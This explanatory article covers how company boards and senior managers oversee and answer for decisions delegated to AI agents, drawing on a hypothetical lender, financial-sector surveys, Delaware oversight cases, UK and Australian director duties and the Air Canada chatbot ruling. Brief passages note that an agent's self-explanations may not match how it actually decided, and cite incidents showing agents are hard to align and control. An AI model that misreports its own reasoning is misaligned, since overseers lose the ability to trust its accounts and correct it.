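# Board oversight of decisions delegated to AI agents

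## What changes when an AI agent makes the decision

Board oversight of AI agents is the part of corporate governance that deals with decisions a company has delegated to them. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies are beginning to let agents quote prices, decide credit applications and direct customers to different services, but their directors are still responsible for the results. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a round-up of legal developments, covers a joint statement of 30 October 2026 in which four British regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. That statement concerned personal agents, which shop or send messages on a user's behalf. The competition authority's guidance for businesses that use agents to deal with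 customers takes the same position, and adds that buying the agent from a supplier does not transfer responsibility for what it does.

Companies' ordinary controls are designed for decisions made by employees. How hard it is for a board to oversee an AI agent's decisions depends on those controls.

### How authority passes down a company

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive, approves the strategy and sets how much risk the company may take. The chief executive hands parts of that authority to managers, who hand smaller parts to staff. Each person's delegated authority is the stated range of decisions they may make on the company's behalf. For example, a junior underwriter, who decides whether to lend, might be allowed to approve loans of up to £10,000 but have to send larger ones to a manager.

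Economists call each of these links a principal-agent relationship. The principal wants something done, but the agent who does it has other interests and usually knows more about the work. Companies manage this relationship with instructions, limits, reports and sanctions. Instructions never cover every case, so limits cap the harm an employee can do by misinterpreting them. Reports let the principal see what happened. Sanctions, from a lost bonus to dismissal, give the employee a reason to follow instructions and report truthfully even when nobody is watching.

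Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that monitors threats to the financial system, applied this idea to AI in a speech published on 11 November 2026. According to Legal 500, Hall thought AI agents might bring a "new age of delegation", but that both delegation and the risk that an agent's aims will differ from its principal's were old. Hall stressed governance, transparency and accountability and did not call for new regulation. The comparison works well for instructions and limits, which a company can write for software much as it does for staff, but less well for reports and hardly at all for sanctions.

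At a hypothetical British consumer lender, AI agents make 20,000 decisions a day: 12,000 price quotes, 3,000 credit decisions and 5,000 customer routings. Routing sends a customer to a chatbot, a call-centre queue or a specialist team, such as the one for people in financial difficulty. If one underwriter could decide 30 applications a day, the credit decisions alone would require 100 underwriters, supervised by team leaders who could ask them in person to explain a decision.

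### Rules, models and agents

The lender could automate a credit decision in several ways. A fixed rule might decline anyone who went bankrupt in the past six years. Somebody at the company wrote the rule, anyone can read it, and the same application always gets the same answer. A predictive model uses past loans to estimate the chance, say 4%, that an applicant will fail to repay. An underwriter, or a fixed rule such as "approve below 5%", then turns that estimate into a decision.

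Financial firms have long used rules and narrow models for credit scoring, underwriting and fraud detection, and many of these systems behaved predictably once in service, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). The report, usually called the Mills Review, appeared in July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, had asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI might affect retail finance by 2030 and beyond.

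An agent gets a goal, such as deciding a loan application within the lending policy, and works out the steps. It might pull a credit file, find that the stated income and the bank statements disagree, write to the applicant for a payslip, then approve the loan and send the contract. Nobody specified that sequence in advance. Mills considers an agent genuine if it decides its own approach, which tools to use and when to seek human input. Mills also complains that the word is losing its meaning because people now apply it to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy, so a board that asks how many agents its company runs should expect disagreement about which systems count.

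Autonomy also differs from automation. Software can already assess a loan application without an underwriter, and Mills notes that adding an AI model to that process leaves the human role unchanged. Machine decisions are therefore not new to a lender's board. When a company uses an agent, it specifies less in advance about how to reach the decision.

### What an agent changes

Over 24 hours, 20,000 decisions come to about 14 a minute, and nobody at the lender reads them as they are made. Agents can also work for longer than before without anyone needing to check on them. Mills cites measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time. That length, defined as the time a person would need for the same work, rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The measurements don't cover loan applications,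 and a 50% success rate is far below what a lender could accept, but the trend matters for anyone planning controls around today's agents.

The volume of an agent's decisions is more worrying for a board because the agent repeats the same mistakes. A hundred underwriters each make different ones. If one of them misreads the income of self-employed applicants, the error affects only that person's 30 files a day, and a colleague may well notice it. An agent with the same misreading applies it to every self-employed applicant. If they make up 15% of the lender's 3,000 daily files, the agent makes 450 faulty decisions a day, all wrong in the same direction, and the other 2,550 show no sign of the problem.

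The models underlying agents can also be inconsistent. Mills warns that they may answer similar questions differently when the prompt, context or settings vary. The lender could therefore treat a whole group wrongly and also treat two near-identical applicants differently, and in a regulated business it may have to show why.

A human underwriter's judgement usually stays sound from one month to the next, but an agent's may not, because the supplier may have updated its underlying model. Mills describes models that change continuously instead of on a fixed release cycle, and that depend on inputs the regulated firm did not create. Even if the software stays the same, customers, products and fraud patterns move away from the conditions in which the firm tested the agent. Both are forms of drift, a change over time in an agent's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier tests unreliable. Drift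 calls for frequent retesting, something like re-interviewing staff every month, which companies do not normally do.

When an AI agent decides on a loan application, the lender has nobody to question or discipline over the decision. An underwriter remembers the file, at least roughly, and has something to lose by lying about it. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but this is newly generated text and may not match the process that produced the decision. Logs of what the agent looked up and did are better evidence, if someone arranged to keep them. The lender can restrict the agent, replace its model or switch it off, which may fix the fault. Dismissing an underwriter might also make the others more careful, but these measures do not have that effect on the next agent.

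Deterrence can therefore act only on the people who chose the agent, set its limits and were supposed to be watching it. British financial regulation already leans this way through the Senior Managers Regime, which assigns responsibilities to named executives and exposes them to personal penalties. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA considers the firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the system or bought it.

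Of a board's controls, instructions and limits carry over best when an AI agent makes the decision, but the board should not assume that even these will work. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) cites recent incidents that illustrated how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them.

### Who answers, and what a control does

Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things, though people use the words loosely. Responsibility is the duty to do a piece of work. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whoever or whatever carried it out. Liability means that a court or regulator can legally make a party pay compensation or a penalty.

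Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties. Suppose a lender's agent wrongly declines a self-employed plumber's loan application. The credit operations team was responsible for running the agent and checking its work. The head of credit is accountable and has to explain the refusal to the board, even though no person made it. The company is liable if the refusal broke the law, and in some circumstances an executive may be too. The agent itself carries none of the three, since nobody can sue, fine or dismiss it. When regulators speak of a firm's "responsibility" for its agents, they generally mean accountability and liability as well.

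Controls differ in when they act. A preventive control stops or limits an action before it takes effect, as when the lender's system blocks any quote above a maximum interest rate. A detective control finds a faulty action after it has taken effect, as a weekly check of a sample of declined applications might. A corrective control repairs the damage and its cause, for example by reopening the plumber's application, paying compensation, or returning to the previous version of the model.

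Whether a review is a preventive or a detective control depends on when it happens. An underwriter who reads a decision before it goes out is a preventive control, and one who reads it the following week is a detective control. With human staff, companies rely heavily on detective controls because few errors accumulate between checks. At the lender, even if the first weekly sample caught the self-employed fault, the agent could already have made 3,150 faulty decisions. This is why so much of the argument about agents concerns preventive controls.

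### Five roles for the person

How much of this applies to a given system depends on what is left for people to do. Mills sorts AI systems on that basis, using a scale that draws on July 2025 work by Feng and colleagues. The levels in the table are named for the human's role, and the AI's autonomy rises from top to bottom. The examples in the last column come from the invented lender.

| Human role | What the AI does | What the person does | At the lender |
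| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Helps on demand | Does the work, with AI as a tool | An underwriter asks for a summary of an applicant's file |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts jointly with the person | Shares the planning and the work | An underwriter and the AI build an affordability calculation together |
| Consultant | Leads the work and recommends | Gives guidance and decides | The AI proposes terms for a small-business loan; an underwriter steers the odd cases |
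| Approver | Prepares or starts actions | Authorises the key steps | The AI assembles a £20,000 offer; an underwriter releases it |
| Observer | Acts continuously within set limits | Monitors results and steps in | The AI routes 5,000 customers a day; a manager watches waiting times and complaints |

The "consultant" is the person whom the AI consults. The term confuses people because it sounds like a job for the AI, and one line of the review's own summary reads that way. The lender runs its 20,000 daily decisions at the observer level, where an agent acts without a person approving each action.

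Mills does not predict full automation for every use. Routine and reversible actions are more likely candidates, while high-value actions, or those that affect a customer's outcome, need stronger controls. A misrouted call is easy to correct, but a refused loan may not be if the applicant has since borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. Mills also finds that existing regulation works well up to the consultant level but comes under strain at the approver and observer levels.

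The cautious response would be to keep every decision at the approver level, with a human in the loop who must approve each action before it happens. At one minute per decision, the lender would need 333 hours of approval a day, or about 42 people doing nothing else for eight hours. One minute is also not long to judge a credit file. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change*, a speech of 30 June 2026, that having a person approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" and that agents may call for more sophisticated forms of governance and accountability.

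The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records similar views from meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants thought agents undermined both the human in the loop and the traditional practice of validating a model by understanding its inner workings. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Firms have an interest in fewer manual checks, so their word alone would not settle the question, but the arithmetic supports their view. Where a person does stay in the loop, Mills wants the firm to specify what that person should do, what information they get, when they can intervene and how the firm records a challenge.

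### How much firms have delegated so far

The best British evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey from the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

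The 80% figure overstates how many firms have handed over actions to agents. The same share, 80%, used agents for decision support, where the agent recommends and a human decides. Some 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% (two firms, if all 105 answered) had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and finish actions with limited human involvement at the time. The figures overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent. On a strict definition, a system that only recommends is not an agent, and the 46% is probably the nearest measure of how many firms have handed over any action.

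Even fewer firms use agents to make decisions about customers. DIGIT reports that 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

These numbers describe only the firms that took part, and Legal 500 relays the caution that comparisons with the 2024 survey need care because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The numbers also count firms rather than decisions, so two firms with broadly autonomous agents might affect very few customers or a great many. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material.

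The new 2% figure is the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents. The earlier survey also produced a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI use cases capable of fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether anything has changed since 2024. The 9% also doesn't mean that people decide the remaining loans, since older automated scoring can approve or refuse an application without being called an agent.

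Some of the survey's findings bear on drift. Outside suppliers provided 39% of reported AI systems and 53% of the highly material ones. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, against 24% for third-party systems. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, DIGIT reports that only around half had ongoing monitoring and periodic review, so many firms check an agent more carefully at launch than afterwards.

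Outside British finance, companies report going further. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. EY sells advice on the subject, and "material" can mean different things to different executives. Still, the gap between 41% and 9% seems too wide for wording alone to explain, and regulated firms have good reasons to move more slowly. The invented lender, whose agents settle 3,000 credit applications a day, would be delegating far more than most of those firms.

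## What the law requires of directors

Directors owe their duties to the company, not to the customers its AI agents deal with. If a lender's AI agent refuses loans unlawfully, the applicants and regulators pursue the lender. If the lender then pays fines or compensation, someone may argue that the directors should cover the loss. In the United States, shareholders usually make this claim through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

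Most of the law on board oversight comes from Delaware, where more than half of America's large public companies are incorporated. Its Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, has spent thirty years deciding how closely directors must watch a business that other people run from day to day.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

The legal duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system that reports key risks to them, and to act in good faith on what it shows. It dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors, who had apparently known nothing about it. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim weak and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that ignorance was not a complete defence, because directors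 had to try in good faith to make sure such news would reach them.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in Stone v. Ritter (2006) and described two ways directors can breach the duty. They can utterly fail to set up any system of reports or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders therefore claim that the board had no system (a missing-system claim), that it ignored warning signs (a red-flag claim), or both. In Stone, a bank called AmSouth had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions. The shareholders lost because the directors had set up a reasonable reporting system and had no warning that it was failing.

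Both claims require bad faith. As the judge Morgan Zurn put it in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), directors must know they are not doing their duty. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough.

Part of the reason is how Delaware divides directors' duties. The duty of care concerns how carefully they decide, and the duty of loyalty concerns whether they act honestly for the company. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do, but no charter can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Stone placed oversight under loyalty, so a charter can't block an oversight claim, but shareholders must show that the directors consciously neglected their job. Judges also distrust hindsight, since almost any corporate disaster looks preventable afterwards.

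Shareholders face another obstacle before trial, and many cases end there. Because the decision to sue belongs to the board, shareholders must either ask the board to sue or set out specific facts showing that asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors would probably be liable themselves. Allen called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Meredith Ervine recalled the remark in *Duty of Oversight* (2026) when Zurn dismissed the Boeing case.

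### Risks that are "mission critical"

How much a board must be told depends on what the company does. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, Blue Bell ran its own testing programme and hired an outside laboratory and auditor. The board met monthly and heard regular reports on operations, which sometimes touched on food safety. But the minutes gave no detail of any food-safety discussion, even though the company's facilities had produced positive listeria tests from 2013 onwards.

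In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders' bad faith claim against Blue Bell's directors go forward. Because Blue Bell sold only food, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors needed their own system for monitoring it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* stresses the court's view that nominal compliance with food regulations did not show that the board had such a system. A lender's board could make the same mistake if engineers tested its credit agent every day and compliance staff approved the results, but the board never discussed whether the agent's decisions were lawful.

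The Blue Bell case reached trial only in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports testimony that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the then chief executive stopped further tests and put the products on sale. The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their evidence about how the company reported problems had surprised the court. The court appears not to have ruled by the end of November. If this was the first full oversight trial, as Bloomberg Law believes, no Delaware judge has yet found directors liable after one.

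### When officers owe the duty too

Officers are the senior executives who run the company, and some also sit on the board. In a January 2023 ruling about McDonald's, summarized on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, the court confirmed that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. It refused to dismiss a claim against the executive who led human resources. An officer's duty generally covers only their own area and includes passing serious warnings upwards.

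The limits became clearer in September 2025, in a case about Teligent, a bankrupt maker of generic drugs. The court let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who were responsible for complying with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules and had allegedly kept problems from the board. It dismissed the claim against the chief financial officer, whose core job did not include FDA compliance. By the same reasoning, a lender's head of credit would owe a duty of oversight for a credit agent, but its head of marketing would not. It is harder to predict whether a chief technology officer would owe that duty, because the technology team may run the agent without having any say in lending policy.

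### Why some claims went forward and Boeing's did not

A Delaware court also refused to dismiss the claims against Teligent's directors. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, for a long period the company allegedly had no board committee responsible for FDA compliance, no rule requiring management to report regulatory problems to the board, and no proper training on the subject. The directors answered that management had sometimes told them about problems. The court held that a system in which managers decide whether and when to report does not meet even the minimum the law requires.

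The red-flag claim against the same directors failed. The board had heard about FDA warning letters and inspection findings, but it seemed not to have grasped how serious they were. Evidence for a missing-system claim weakens a red-flag claim, because the worse a board's information, the harder it is to show that directors knowingly ignored a warning.

The claimant in Teligent was an administrator acting for the bankrupt company, who had an easier task than most claimants. The administrator sued directly and so did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. The ruling decided only that the allegations were good enough to proceed, and in August 2026 the court was still dealing with the defendants' request to seek judgment without a trial.

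In January 2026 the court let another oversight claim proceed, against directors and the chief executive of the property brokerage eXp. The claim concerned sexual misconduct, which Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) calls a rare basis for such a suit. The duty therefore covers more than product safety and compliance with a specialist regulator's rules.

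Boeing's directors have faced oversight claims twice, both times before Zurn. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. At the time, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. In 2021 Zurn let almost all the claims against the directors proceed, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The company received $237.5 million in the settlement. The board created a safety committee and agreed to include at least three directors with relevant expertise.

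In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. By then the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the directors had discussed safety at every board meeting.

The shareholders tried to use this reporting against the board. In 95 pages of their complaint, they described what management had told the directors and treated nearly every update as a red flag. Zurn objected that this would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty. Some of the updates concerned ordinary business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce. Two annual compliance reports mentioned formal notices from the aviation regulator, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what the notices were about.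 Other updates described real faults, such as debris left inside aircraft, but a red flag has to warn of something close to the harm that followed, and these faults had no connection with the missing bolts.

The reports most awkward for the board concerned "stamping", in which workers wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Management reported that non-compliance had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023. Zurn still saw no red flag, because management had investigated the causes, retrained staff and kept reporting back.

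The two Boeing rulings are the best available evidence that board reporting matters, since the company, the judge and the broad risk were the same, but they don't perfectly isolate its effect. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, point out that the door plug caused only minor injuries and that nobody showed the board had deliberately delayed dealing with violations. They also think Zurn, the judge, took a narrower view of directors' liability than other recent rulings, so a different judge might have been less lenient about the stamping.

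### Business risk and breaking the law

Directors may take business risks, but they may not choose to break the law, however profitable that would be. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling on the difference: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." If a lender's board decides to lend to people with poor credit histories and a recession leaves many unable to repay, judges will not second-guess the decision. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors decided honestly and on proper information.

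The clearest example of illegality is Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive, according to shareholders, knowingly broke mine-safety laws to save money. SolarWinds, a software company that hackers breached, is an example of business risk. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, on Harvard's Business AI Ethics blog, notes that the court accepted that the harm was large and that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company. The directors still won in 2022. How much to spend on keeping criminals out is a business decision unless a statute or regulation says otherwise.

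Most real cases are less clear than either, because a board usually discovers a violation it did not choose and has to decide how fast to end it. Yim and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank, whose directors responded to warnings of illegal practices but took a year and a half to stop them. The court allowed the claim to proceed because the board seemed to have delayed to find a way to replace the income the bank would lose. Boeing's board also knew of continuing non-compliance, but Boeing's management was trying to fix it, whereas Regions' board appeared to be choosing profit over compliance.

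### When an agent breaks the law

Suppose an American lender incorporated in Delaware runs the same agents as the British one. If its credit agent approves too many people who later default, the lender has lost money on a business risk, but if the agent marks applicants down because part of their income comes from public benefits, the lender violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If this affected 5% of the 3,000 daily applications, the agent would make 150 unlawful decisions a day.

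Whether the directors were liable would depend on what they had arranged to find out and what they then did. A board that heard about the agent only when an executive chose to mention it would be like Teligent's. A board that received regular reports on refusals and complaints, and saw managers working on the faults, would be like Boeing's in 2026 and would probably not be liable, even if the repairs were slow to work.

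A board that knew about the fault and kept the agent running would face a much greater risk of liability. If the directors left it on for six months to avoid hiring 100 underwriters, the agent would make another 27,000 unlawful decisions, and the case would start to resemble Regions Bank. A court might allow less time to stop an agent than to retrain a factory's workers, because the lender can switch the agent off in minutes and knows roughly how many people each day of delay will harm.

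Pricing law can be harder to apply. An agent that charges more than a legal maximum interest rate has plainly broken the law, but lawyers may disagree about whether an agent that learns to match its rivals' prices without any agreement has broken competition law. Directors who honestly believed that such price matching was lawful would not have acted in bad faith, even if a court later disagreed.

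By May 2026 no court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI, and none appears to have since, so lawyers are arguing by analogy. Those who expect liability begin with Marchand. Pierluigi Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can itself become a mission-critical risk when a company depends on it to meet its legal obligations. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, warns that piecemeal checks at the operating level will not satisfy the duty, because the board needs a view of AI risk across the whole company.

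Matera also identifies a kind of red flag that older cases rarely involved, which is a sign that the monitoring itself has stopped working. Examples include drift and a fall in the number of alerts, which a board might mistake for good news when the system has only stopped detecting problems. If an agent's compliance reports look clean while complaints to the regulator rise, directors have reason to doubt the reports. Matera writes mainly about AI that monitors compliance, but the point applies equally to agents that make decisions.

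The argument that directors would rarely be liable is that liability requires bad faith. Matera accepts that directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appears, and thinks AI does not change the legal standard. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, in a memorandum summarised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), says directors seldom face liability if the board monitors the company's main risks, responds to what it learns and keeps a record. Wachtell advises companies and their boards, so this conclusion suits its clients, but the Boeing case supports it.

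The sceptics have the stronger argument when a board takes a serious interest in its agents. Boards that take no interest are more exposed, and they can pay heavily without losing at trial. Shareholders brought an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog notes, and the two sides settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025.

Agents may also make such claims easier to prepare. Delaware gives shareholders a right to inspect certain company records before they sue, and Boeing's shareholders built much of their complaint from board papers they obtained this way. Matera expects AI systems to generate richer records of whether directors were paying attention. Those records would also help a diligent board, because Ervine notes that good documents sometimes persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue.

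### Relying on people and relying on software

Delaware law does not require directors to check everything themselves. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside advisers, if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject falls within the adviser's expertise. A lender's directors can therefore rely on a head of credit who reports that the lender's AI agent complies with lending law, unless they have reason to doubt the report.

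An AI system's own output fits this wording badly because the statute refers to officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and software is none of these. Software also has no professional competence in the usual sense, and directors can't question it as they would an auditor. Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026, trace directors' right to rely on others to the board's power to delegate daily operations to management. On that reasoning, a report that an officer prepared with AI and presented to the board should still count as the officer's report, but a chatbot's answer to a director's question does not come from an officer.

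A defence lawyer could argue that the output is one of the company's records, or that the supplier is an expert the company chose carefully. No court has settled the point. Even where section 141(e) applies, Matera thinks it would offer little protection to a board that adopted an AI system, left all oversight to it and never reviewed whether it still deserved that trust.

Directors can also miss warnings when they use AI to read board papers. For example, a director might ask a chatbot to summarise 400 pages of papers, and the summary might leave out a rise in complaints about the credit agent. Goodwin (2026) argues that tools which select and frame what directors read become part of the board's own reporting system, and need the same approval, controls and periodic review that the board would demand of management.

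### Britain and Australia

British and Australian directors face a stricter standard, because carelessness can be enough to breach their duties.

| | Delaware (oversight claims) | United Kingdom | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault required | Bad faith | Lack of reasonable care, skill and diligence | Lack of reasonable care and diligence |
| Who typically acts | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | The company or its liquidator; the government, to disqualify a director | The regulator, ASIC |
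| Can the company waive directors' liability to it for negligence? | Yes, for damages | No | No |

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can sue directors without waiting for shareholders to do so. In ASIC v Healey (2011), it sued the directors of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres. Centro's 2007 accounts classed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out large guarantees. The directors had relied on management and the auditors, who had missed the errors. Justice John Middleton held that directors could take advice but could not delegate reading and understanding the accounts. These directors already knew about much of the debt, so careful reading should have made them ask questions.

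Centro's directors complained about the volume of their board papers. Middleton answered that a board can control how much information it receives. A court could give the same answer to a director who had read only an AI summary. Australian law protects directors who rely on employees and professional advisers, but only if they first make an independent assessment of what they are told, which is hard to do from a summary alone. The court declared that Centro's non-executive directors had broken the law but imposed no further penalty on them.

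In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court compares a director with a reasonably diligent person doing the same job, and expects more from one who has special knowledge. A board's AI expert could therefore face a higher standard than the other directors. Shareholders need the court's permission to continue a derivative claim, and few seek it, so British directors are more likely to face disqualification, or a claim from a liquidator after the company fails, than a shareholder suit like the one against Boeing's directors. Executives at financial firms are also subject to the Senior Managers Regime.

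The British case closest to the problem of AI agents concerns a human trader. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, its trader in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million. Leeson had reported remarkable profits from trading that should have carried little risk, and senior executives did not understand how that was possible. On the government's application, the court disqualified three of the bank's directors. It held that directors may delegate work but must continue to supervise it, and must keep enough knowledge of the business to do so.

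## Who answers for an agent's decision

When an AI agent wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant may bring a claim against the lender, a regulator may pursue the executive in charge, and the lender may try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier. The applicant's claim does not have to wait for the other two disputes and does not depend on their outcome.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot suggested buying an ordinary ticket and applying for the discount after the trip. The same answer linked to an Air Canada page that contradicted it, according to DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt claimed the $880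 difference between the ordinary and bereavement fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada in February 2024. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal had to find that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot's information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in giving it, and that Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) puts the damages at $650.88.

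In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It did not explain this argument. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Air Canada may not have meant to claim that the chatbot was a separate entity, but its argument would have been weak even for a human call-centre worker, since employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work.

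The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. A lender therefore can't count on accurate terms on its website to protect it from liability when its agent tells customers something different.

The ruling is a modest precedent, because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts and this chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might sign a contract. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The claim also depended on negligence, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. Many rules for lenders are stricter. If a lender's agent charges more than a legal maximum interest rate, the lender has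 broken the law however carefully it tested the agent.

### Why the agent cannot be liable

Mills cites the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, as saying that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Even if a court accepted a claim against a lender's credit agent, the applicant would collect nothing, because the agent owns nothing. A company, though also artificial, is a legal person with assets that a court can seize and directors who can settle a claim.

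Parliaments could change this. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not take it up. Mills found that the debate about legal personality continues.

The best argument for legal personality is that it could help victims get compensation. When a developer, a supplier and a lender have all contributed to a fault, an applicant may be unable to prove which of them was careless, but a fund attached to the agent could pay without that proof.

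Somebody has to put money into the fund, and might put in too little. The hypothetical lender's agent gets 3,150 decisions wrong in a week by misreading self-employed applicants' income. If each costs £200 to put right, the bill is £630,000. If the lender had given the agent its own legal personality and £100,000, customers would be £530,000 short, and the lender would keep the profits from the agent's other work. A law that made the lender liable without proof of fault, and required it to insure, would help the same victims without that shortfall.

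### What a senior manager answers for

Making the company pay does not settle who inside it should have prevented the harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to penalise senior bankers, who could often say that the failure had happened in someone else's area or that a committee had taken the decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

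The regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what that person is accountable for. Banks and larger firms must assign every part of the business to a senior manager. Smaller firms have fewer approved roles, so the head of credit at a small lender might not be a senior manager, and the chief executive would answer for lending. The hypothetical lender is large enough for its head of credit to be a senior manager.

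The regime does not require each AI agent to have a named owner, and an owner does not have to be a senior manager. The lender might make a product manager the owner of its routing agent, but the senior manager in charge of customer service would still have to supervise that owner. One of the regime's conduct rules requires senior managers to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the work effectively. The regulators wrote this rule with human deputies in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent.

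Under what lawyers call the duty of responsibility, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves four things:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. The breach happened in a part of the business that the person was responsible for managing.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

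If the lender's credit agent broke the rules on assessing whether borrowers can afford a loan, the regulator would probably have little difficulty establishing the first three. The argument would be about whether the senior manager responsible for that area had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who had would not be personally liable for it. Under its guidance, the FCA judges these steps by the circumstances at the time, without hindsight.

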